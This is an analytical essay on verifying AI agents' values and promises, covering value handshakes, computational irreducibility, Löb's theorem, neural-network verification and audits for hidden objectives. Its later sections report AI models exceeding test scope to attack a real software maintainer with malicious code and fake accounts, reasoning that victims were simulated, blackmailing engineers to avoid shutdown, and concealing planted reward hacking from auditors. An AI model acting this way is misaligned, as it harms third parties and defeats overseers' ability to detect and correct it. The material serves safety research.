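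The survey also reports a "verifier tax". In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. None of the surveyed approaches achieved all of the survey's five aims, which include never approving an unsafe plan, never rejecting a safe one, and leaving the agent useful.

The critics seem right about values, and the supporters seem right about narrower properties. Proving that a program can't take more than 50 units of S doesn't require a definition of welfare. But each such prohibition is only another commitment, and no list of commitments covers every case. Proving that an agent cares would require a definition of caring that humanity would accept, and proofs of narrower properties don't supply one.

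### Building a successor together

The two sides could avoid this problem by writing the values themselves. In Wei Dai's idea, they jointly build a successor that receives everything they own and maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. Some writers call this a value handshake.

Suppose the successor gives weight a to the inspector's payoff and 1 − a to the candidate's. It picks whichever of the four outcomes of the division has the highest score.

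| Outcome (inspector's payoff, candidate's payoff) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave the extra S (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the inspector seizes it (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Only the candidate seizes it (0, 3) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both seize it (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any weight on humanity's payoff between one third and two thirds, the successor leaves the extra S alone. At 0.8, it takes the extra share for humanity, and the candidate gets 0. The candidate would reject this, because it can get 1 without a merger. The weights also mean nothing until the sides agree on units. If the paperclip AI counted in half-paperclips, its payoffs would double, and equal weights would favour it as much as a weight of one third on humanity's payoff does now.

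The candidate could also misstate its utility function. If it claimed to value seizing the S alone at 5, a successor with equal weights would score that outcome 2.5 and let it happen. The inspector can protect itself in this one deal without knowing what the candidate really wants, because it can calculate what the proposed successor would do and refuse. It has less protection if the successor will make millions of later decisions that nobody can list beforehand, since an exaggerated utility function would bias all of them.

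The successor should be easier to verify than an existing agent, as Dai expected, because the two sides can choose a simple design, demand a proof for each part, and watch it being built at a neutral site. They still have to check that the term "lives" counts living people and "paperclips" counts paperclips, but here each side has a strong motive to check the term it cares about.

They then have to verify the transfer. If each side hands over its resources separately, each does better by holding some back, so the transfer is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Say a side that holds back is caught with probability d before the merger is complete, in which case the merger is cancelled and both get 1. If the inspector transfers everything, an honest candidate gets 2, and one that holds back averages 3(1 − d) + d, or 3 − 2d. The honest candidate therefore does better if d is more than one half. But if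 the inspector holds back too, an honest candidate averages only d, while one that also holds back gets 1. Monitoring that catches cheating more than half the time therefore makes an honest merger stable, but it doesn't stop both sides from cheating if each expects the other to.

If a computer took control of both sides' resources in a single step, neither side would have to go first, but this would hold only for the resources the computer can reach. The original agents would still exist, and the paperclip AI might have an undeclared factory or have built a second successor that cares only about paperclips. The inspector would have to account for hidden machines, just as it had to when showing that no other program was running.

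In online discussions, some proponents argue that nobody has to shut the original agents down, because a successor with the combined resources will outcompete them. Sceptics answer that one side could attack while the other's resources are tied up in the joint project. The proponents' argument works only if the candidate held back little compared with what the successor received, which the inspector also has to verify.

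Leskelä considers having agents jointly build an arbitrator whose only goal would be to judge whether agents intend to keep their promises. If the builders have similar abilities, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. Unlike the successor, however, the arbitrator has to understand the existing agents. Leskelä points out that people, with billions of neurons each, still can't explain most of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons after years of work. An arbitrator might need to be vastly larger than the agents it judged, and to keep growing as they did. The agents would pay for it only while the trade it made possible was worth more than its cost.

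### The price of being easy to check

Designs that are easy to check restrict what an agent can do. An agent that must stop after a fixed number of steps can't take on longer projects, and a filter has to evaluate every output and sometimes replaces a useful one.

Leskelä discusses an argument that choosing a model people can understand may sacrifice little performance. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so some of them are probably easy to understand. She doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially where agents compete and computing power matters. Building an agent from separate modules might also help, since an inspector could examine them one at a time. But she thinks an effective agent's reasoning is unlikely to divide cleanly enough to stop it from using trustworthy modules for an underhanded purpose.

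Leskelä expects that if AIs do rebuild themselves to be readable, they will first go through a period in which they are very capable but still can't make credible promises. Whether rebuilding pays depends on how much of an agent's income comes from deals that require trust. Suppose an opaque agent gets 1 from each such deal, because inspectors refuse to cooperate with it, and a readable one gets 2. If the agent earns 100 a year from its other work and would lose 5 per cent of that by becoming readable, rebuilding pays only if it makes more than five such deals a year. A rival that makes fewer will stay opaque and keep the 5 per cent for other uses.

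A much easier option is for the candidate to keep its opaque mind and submit a short program for each deal. DUPOC already rewards programs that are easy to verify, and the candidate keeps all its other abilities. The paperclip AI therefore has a strong incentive to make its promises provable, but much less reason to make its values readable unless an inspector refuses to deal with it otherwise.

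## Predicting conduct from values that are already known

Even if the inspector has read an agent's values correctly and its code will never change, the inspector can't predict what the agent will do from its values alone. Conduct also depends on what the agent believes, which options it has, how it chooses among them and how much computing it can do before it has to act. Leskelä makes a related point about bargaining, that being able to interpret an agent's decisions doesn't mean being able to simulate them in a particular deal.

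### An agent with a price

Suppose a candidate has promised not to seize any S. It gains 0.1 for each unit it seizes and loses 6 if it breaks a promise, because it dislikes doing so. If R units are available, keeping the promise scores 0 and seizing them all scores 0.1R − 6, so the candidate breaks its promise whenever R is above 60.

An inspector that tests a copy with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units sees it keep the promise every time. At 50 units, breaking the promise would score −1. An agent that would not break a promise for any amount produces the same test results.

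Reading the code is much better than testing here, since anyone who finds the 0.1 and the 6 can calculate the figure of 60. But that figure assumes that the candidate is certain a seizure would succeed, sees only two options and picks the one with the higher score. Changing one of those assumptions gives a quite different figure.

| What changes | Units above which the candidate breaks its promise |
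|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| It thinks a seizure has only a 40% chance of success | 150 |
| It thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side has already cheated, which would cancel the promise | 30 |
| It finds a loophole that yields 30% of the S without breaking the promise | About 86, and it uses the loophole in every smaller deal |
| It keeps the promise unless breaking it would score at least 4 | 100 (it breaks the promise at exactly 100 too) |

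Whether it finds the loophole may depend only on how long it has to think.

The AI's choice of program also depends on its beliefs about the other side. Clifton considers a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra move, "punish", which leaves the other player worse off than mutual defection does, say with −10. The paperclip AI might suspect that the inspector's program punishes FairBot but only defects against DefectBot. If the probability of this is P, and the inspector's program otherwise cooperates with FairBot, submitting FairBot earns an expected 2(1 − P) − 10P, or 2 − 12P, and submitting DefectBot earns 1. The AI therefore submits DefectBot if P is above 1/12. Clifton finds the situation implausible, though rationality alone doesn't rule it out.

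Trained systems also vary with their circumstances. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that the same model shows very different value priorities as a chatbot and as an agent.

### Processes with no shortcut

An inspector that knew an agent's values, beliefs and options could in principle calculate what the agent would do, but the calculation might be as long as the agent's own. For example, Clifton worries that simulation may be the only way to learn how willing a complex agent is to fight. Whatever determines that willingness may be hard to summarize.

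The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to predict its result without working through its steps. His examples were cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under one of them, a single 1 spreads by one cell in each direction at every step, so anyone can write down the thousandth row at once. Under others, the only known way to get the thousandth row is to work through the 999 before it.

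Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a process irreducible if any machine that computes its nth state, for every n, must pass through something very close to each earlier state on the way. "Very close" means that another machine can recover the earlier state with negligible extra work. They prove that no machine can compute the states of such a process faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. They list the automata Rule 30 and Rule 110 as candidates, but do not prove that any particular process meets the definition.

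The definition is about a whole series of questions. For any one question, there is a fast program that just prints the answer, although someone has to know the answer to write it. The limit also applies only to the number of steps, so an inspector with a machine ten times as fast could simulate a day of the candidate's thinking in under two and a half hours. To predict a year of the candidate's conduct, however, the inspector would also need to know what the rest of the world will do to the candidate in that year.

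An irreducible process can still have predictable features. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to replace each of the 256 elementary cellular automata with a coarser one that tracks blocks of cells. They succeeded for 240. Under Rule 146, for example, single cells look random. But if we group the cells in threes and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule.

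Rule 110 can simulate any computer, so Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as irreducible. Yet they found that the pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 only if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 000, so one of these must have produced the pattern's middle 0. But in all three cases, if the cells on either side of that 0 become 1, one of the outer cells must become 1 too.

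- After 000, the cell on the left becomes 0, but the pattern needs a 1 there.
- After 111, the cell on the left becomes 1 only if the cell beyond it held 0. That farther cell then becomes 1, but the pattern needs a 0.
- After 100, the cell on the right becomes 1 only if the cell beyond it held 1. That farther cell then becomes 1, but the pattern needs a 0.

This covers every starting row and every later step, without simulating any of them.

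*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and argues that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. The motion of air molecules in a room is extremely complicated, but a one-line law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. This view seems too optimistic for an inspector. The gas law works because it averages over a huge number of molecules, whereas the inspector may need to predict a single decision, which a small detail of the candidate's reasoning could change.

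### Values that lose their meaning

The candidate's model of the world can improve while its code stays the same, and a value defined in terms of the old model may not fit the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer applies, and it has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

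In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. His method looks for a translation between the two models, in both directions, that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. A simple search program produced this translation:

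| Position in the new model | Matching position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translation preserves the agent's goal, since the new right-hand end scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If the agent had instead wanted to stand at position 2, the same translation would give the new position 2 a score of 1 and position 3 a score of about 0.5. An inspector that had read the original goal perfectly would not have found that partial score in it.

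The search also stopped at different translations depending on where it started, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. An inspector would therefore need to know the translation routine as well as the goal, and perhaps the random numbers the routine starts from. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

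A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same thing under any model. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and a reading is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate.

How much this matters probably depends on the level at which a value is defined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the things people value exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, which is why a revolution in physics doesn't change human values. A candidate that values human lives could likewise learn new physics without trouble. Learning that a stored brain scan could be revived would cause more trouble, because the candidate's concept of a life might not determine whether the scan counts as one. The paper leaves open what happens to values when the high-level picture changes radically.

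### Values defined by reflection

An agent's code might contain a procedure such as "do what I would endorse after long reflection" instead of a finished goal. The inspector can verify that this procedure governs every decision and still not know what those decisions will be.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI acting on behalf of humanity work out, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. To show how much this can differ from what people want now, Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that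 killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in this sense. An inspector who looked only at Fred's strongest current desire would wrongly predict that an AI built to serve him in this way would act on it.

Yudkowsky names several ways the result could be hard to know or use. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on chance or takes too much computation to work out. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when a person would want a banana only if they didn't get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person it came from.

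Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. The AI he proposes would therefore need much stronger evidence to do something than to refrain from it. If its predictions of what people would want were too uncertain or contradictory, it would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. An inspector could try to check for these safeguards without knowing what people's future selves would value.

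In a simple case, the inspector can also bound the result. A candidate that values a billion lives as much as w paperclips cooperates over the S, whatever the inspector does, if w is above one half. If w is now 0.6 and each round of reflection can change it by at most 0.005, then w is still at least 0.55 after ten rounds, whichever arguments the candidate considers. After twenty rounds, w could have fallen to one half, so cooperation is no longer guaranteed. After a million rounds, w could have almost any value, and if the candidate's reflection is irreducible, the inspector can find that value only by doing the reflecting itself.

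### Trusting an agent that is smarter than its inspector

Besides lacking time or information, the inspector may also be less intelligent than the candidate. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. LessWrong's *Vinge's Principle* states the underlying idea that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Someone who could always predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making them.

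*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its ultimate goals. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

The proof doesn't cover an inspector that runs a copy of the candidate's code, since a person can operate a chess program without understanding chess. It also matters little in simple situations. For example, the paperclip AI has two moves when dividing S, and when neither side can see the other's code, anyone who knows the AI's values can predict that it will defect. It is much harder to predict what it will do with the S afterwards.

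Yampolskiy accepts that some predictions are possible, and knowing an agent's goal can support strong ones. Yudkowsky's example uses an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer is equally unsure of either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title as the name for being less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their outcome.

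Reasoning about such an agent without foreseeing its actions is called Vingean reflection. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a report on it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly about AIs that design their own successors. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, can't represent this kind of reasoning. The standard version assumes an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would already know what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares thought formal proofs were the best model available, though they doubted real agents would rely on proofs alone.

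### Proving something about every action

A proof can cover actions that nobody has foreseen. Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection* that the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". Without predicting particular actions, the inspector tries to prove that for every action the candidate takes, that action doesn't seize the S.

An inspector who tries to prove that an agent will act safely runs into Löb's theorem if the agent also reasons by proof. Suppose the agent acts only after proving in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and the inspector uses Peano arithmetic too. The inspector knows that any action the agent takes is provably safe, but by Löb's theorem, the inspector can get from "provably safe" to "safe" only by proving the action safe itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*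 (2013) shows that this prevents the inspector from trusting the agent even if the inspector knows for certain that the agent reasons correctly. The inspector would have to redo each of the agent's proofs, which defeats the purpose of relying on a smarter agent.

An inspector with a stronger system can sometimes get past this. Suppose it uses PA+1, and "safe" means that a certain program never seizes the S. If the candidate had proved a program safe and the program then seized the S, a record of the run would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic that the program was unsafe. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. So the inspector can trust all of the candidate's safety proofs without seeing any of them. But an agent that approves successors in this way has to give each one a weaker system than its own, so the extra axioms eventually run out.

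An agent that naively trusts itself without such a hierarchy can also put off an important task forever, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Each day it reasons that it needn't do the task because it can trust its future self to do it. *Embedded Agency* reports that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any outcome above a set threshold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's obstacle by giving up some of the usual assumptions.

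The approach works well when someone can write down exactly what must stay true. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a programming language whose users can change its rules while a program is running. A small checker admits a change only if it comes with a proof, verified in Lean, that everything the language could already do still gives the same result. One user might make a number at the start of a list multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4), which previously meant nothing, gives 24. The checker accepts this because existing expressions are unaffected; for example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result. Amin can therefore guarantee that every future version of the language will preserve existing results, without knowing what changes people or AIs will propose.

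That guarantee requires an exact rule for the checker to apply. The inspector could write a similar rule for the candidate that would seize S for a large enough gain, accepting only a program that discards any plan to seize S before it compares scores. A proof about that program would hold whether 61 units or 61 million were at stake, and whatever the candidate believed about its chances. Nobody has an equally exact rule for acting humanely, which is the specification problem. Kumar (2017) thought proofs about AI were premature for this reason, although he already saw a use for formal methods in some areas, including reasoning about more powerful agents.

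Even an exact rule can stop meaning what the inspector intended. An inspector might prove that an agent always maximises "lives". If the agent later starts counting stored brain scans as lives, the proof will still be valid, but the agent may let patients die to make room for more scans.

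## Inspecting trained neural networks

An inspector can prove that an agent maximises "lives" only if its program contains something like a variable called "lives". The programs of today's AI agents usually don't. Their source code in the ordinary sense is a short program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. Two quite different language models could share that code and differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts little by little until the output scores well. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights.

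Suppose the paperclip AI is a network of this kind and hands over its short program and all its weights. The inspector then has everything it needs to work out how the network responds to any input. But it can't look up how much the network cares about human lives, because whatever determines this is probably spread across millions of weights that also do other things.

### What an exhaustive check would cost

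An inspector could in principle check whether a language model ever answers "seize" by running it on every message that fits in its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once, because each run always finishes. In practice there are far too many messages to try. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 messages of just 20 tokens.

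The inspector could try to reason about the arithmetic instead. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods quickly check whether any input with that pattern leads to "seize". But 300 units can have up to 2^300 patterns. As Großmann recounts, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete.

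A problem belongs to the class NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is an input that makes the network misbehave, and the inspector checks it by running the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Network checking is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle known as 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions such as "x or y or z". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test one condition:

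1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

The result is 0 if x, y and z are all 0, and 1 otherwise. Where a condition needs x to be false, the network uses 1 − x in place of x. A final unit adds the results for all m conditions and subtracts m − 1, so it outputs 1 if every condition holds and 0 if any fails. If the candidate connects that unit to "seize", the network seizes the S on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

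Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Any estimate of the minimum time for checking networks is now unsupported if it relied on the hypothesis. The NP-completeness result stands, because it only shows that puzzles can be translated into networks. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in time that grows only polynomially, which is the P versus NP question.

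A method that takes less than exponential time could still be too slow to use. If checking n units took 2^√n steps, a network of 10,000 units would need 2^100 steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that does 10^18 steps a second.

Language models are transformers, networks that draw on other tokens when processing each token. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about a simplified type, in which each token draws on only one position at a time. Checking simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponentially growing memory. No polynomial-time method exists for such problems, even if P equals NP. The extra difficulty arises because messages can be of unlimited length. If messages have a modest maximum length, the inspector can confirm a bad one by running the network on it, and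 the problem is back in NP.

These worst-case results don't establish how hard a particular trained network is to check. Theory also shows that some hidden behaviours can escape efficient inspection even when the inspector has full access to the weights.

### Agents with memory and tools

In an AI agent, a program called a harness runs the network repeatedly, each time passing it the results of its last action and any notes it has saved. The context window limits how much the network can process in each run, but the agent's files can keep growing, and many agents can write and execute programs. With unlimited storage, such an agent could carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem would apply to questions about what it will ever do. Real storage is finite, but this hardly makes verification easier, for agents or for ordinary programs.

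The notes also matter in practice, because one sentence in a note can change what the same weights do, and examining the weights doesn't cover notes the agent writes later.

The harness also affects which values an agent acts on. *Agent-ValueBench* contains 394 simulated working environments and 4,335 tasks, each of which forces a choice between two values without stating the conflict. The values come from 28 systems in psychology. Psychologists checked two sample solutions for each task, one favouring each value, and a language model then scored the agents' actions against a task-specific list of criteria. The study tested 14 models with four harnesses in more than 60,000 runs.

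The 14 models had similar profiles. On an inventory of moral concerns, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 of them, and on an inventory of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all of them. Switching the harness changed the results by different amounts for different models. Adding skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads for certain kinds of work, changed them more. An inspector therefore has to examine the weights, the harness and the instruction files together. A profile that nearly every model shares is also weak evidence about any one of them, since a model that only imitated those values would presumably have it too.

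### Stated and enacted values

An inspector could ask a language model what it values. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and in nine of the 43 runs the model exceeded the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. It referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

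Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When an agent's context window fills up, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating these facts about the maintainer. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the tools so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

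After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harmful. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models.

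The attack alone doesn't show which value was missing. A model that doesn't care about strangers would attack, and so would one that cares but has convinced itself that the stranger is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of the second. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Every invalid argument they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

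The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect it is caused by training that rewards finished tasks, though they had little information about the training. For an inspector trying to predict behavior, an agent whose beliefs reliably shift to suit the task is much like one that gives little weight to the people who get hurt.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

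| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
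| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 carried out the attack, but their written reasoning suggests that they have different dispositions. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult, so it might have attacked an easier target.

The low rates for the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret. Their output often included suspicions that the scenario was an alignment test, compared with only 2 per cent of runs for Mythos 5. The newer models may have better values, or they may be better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent rate may not carry over to real systems either. All the scenarios involved hacking, and the evidence about the models' reasons comes from their own statements, which nobody can fully verify.

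### How far trained values carry

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, says more broadly that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This claim is more credible because it is an admission by the company that did the training.

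OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result. The researchers trained a model partway through its development on documents about AIs, some showing good conduct and some bad. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the later training that teaches a model to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the kind of document the model had seen made no substantial difference. The researchers describe these as early results.

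Training can also make a test less reliable. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an Anthropic study in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but not its misconduct in audits that used different scenarios. Teaching models the reasons for good conduct seems to improve their behavior more broadly. An inspector that publishes its test scenarios therefore risks getting models that do well on them but behave no better elsewhere, even if nobody meant to build a model that fakes good values.

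### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well inspection finds hidden aims by training a model to have one and asking someone else to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of four auditing teams found the objective. A human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents.

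In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of withholding information from users who might harm animals. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

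| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write next | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcript summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

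In the three best cases, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than conversation, partly because it seldom used them well.

The three best techniques involve running the network in ways that an ordinary chat service doesn't allow, but not looking inside it. An inspector with the weights can run the network however it likes, and that freedom was the most useful benefit of having the weights in these tests.

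Reading the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input, added less. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can label. Another is an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. The result depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average.
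- On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent.
- With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. On one version of that model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but 15 with each of two prompting techniques. Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other users normally. None of the internal tools helped with that one, but when the model was made to write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up the clue.

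Auditors don't always draw the right conclusion from good evidence. When one auditor examined a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training.

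*Pando* (2026) points out that an apparent gain from inspecting a model's internals may just reflect better questions, if questioning could have revealed the behaviour anyway. The paper therefore compares models that explain their decisions faithfully with models that give no explanation or a misleading one. For the faithful models, questioning matched or outperformed every internal method.

Audits by questioning also work best on models that mention their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79, across a set of models with planted biases, between how often a model mentioned its bias and how well an auditor without internal access found it. A mimic would say nothing about its aims, so such audits are most likely to miss this kind of candidate.

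Models may also be putting less of their thinking into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to monitor activations directly. His team has moved from trying to understand a network completely to developing tools that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Neither team is close to reading a network's values from its weights.

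The value of a clean audit depends on the detection rate. Suppose that 40 per cent of candidates are honest, the rest are mimics, and the audit never flags an honest one. If it detects 58 per cent of mimics, 61 per cent of the candidates that pass are honest. If it detects only 22.2 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest group of models in AuditBench, 46 per cent of those that pass are honest. Accepting candidates that pass is worthwhile only when more than half of them are honest, so the inspector should accept them in the first case and refuse them in the second.

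### A far more capable judge

If agents of similar ability can't read one another, a much more powerful system might be able to. Leskelä's arbitrator, which the agents would build jointly, relies on this idea. It would judge promises but leave punishment to others, which she thinks would make it more acceptable to agents that disagree about the rules. In the division of S, a trusted verdict would raise each side's payoff from 1 to 2, so neither side would give up more than 1 for it. The resources the arbitrator uses might be needed only temporarily, because it would have less to do once most of the valuable agreements were in place.

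Leskelä doesn't expect the arbitrator to read intentions straight from a network. She follows her example of the worm with 302 neurons by saying that nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action. The arbitrator would have to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and other signs the agent had failed to hide.

Existing models have done badly at a simple version of this task, working out someone's values from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave nine language models 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between two AI assistants, in which a moral value and a superficial feature always went together. For instance, the user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The test then swapped the features,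 so the model had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that wrote informally or a fair one that wrote formally.

The nine models followed the moral value only 30 per cent of the time on average, and each did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the deeper value helped, but they stayed below 50 per cent.

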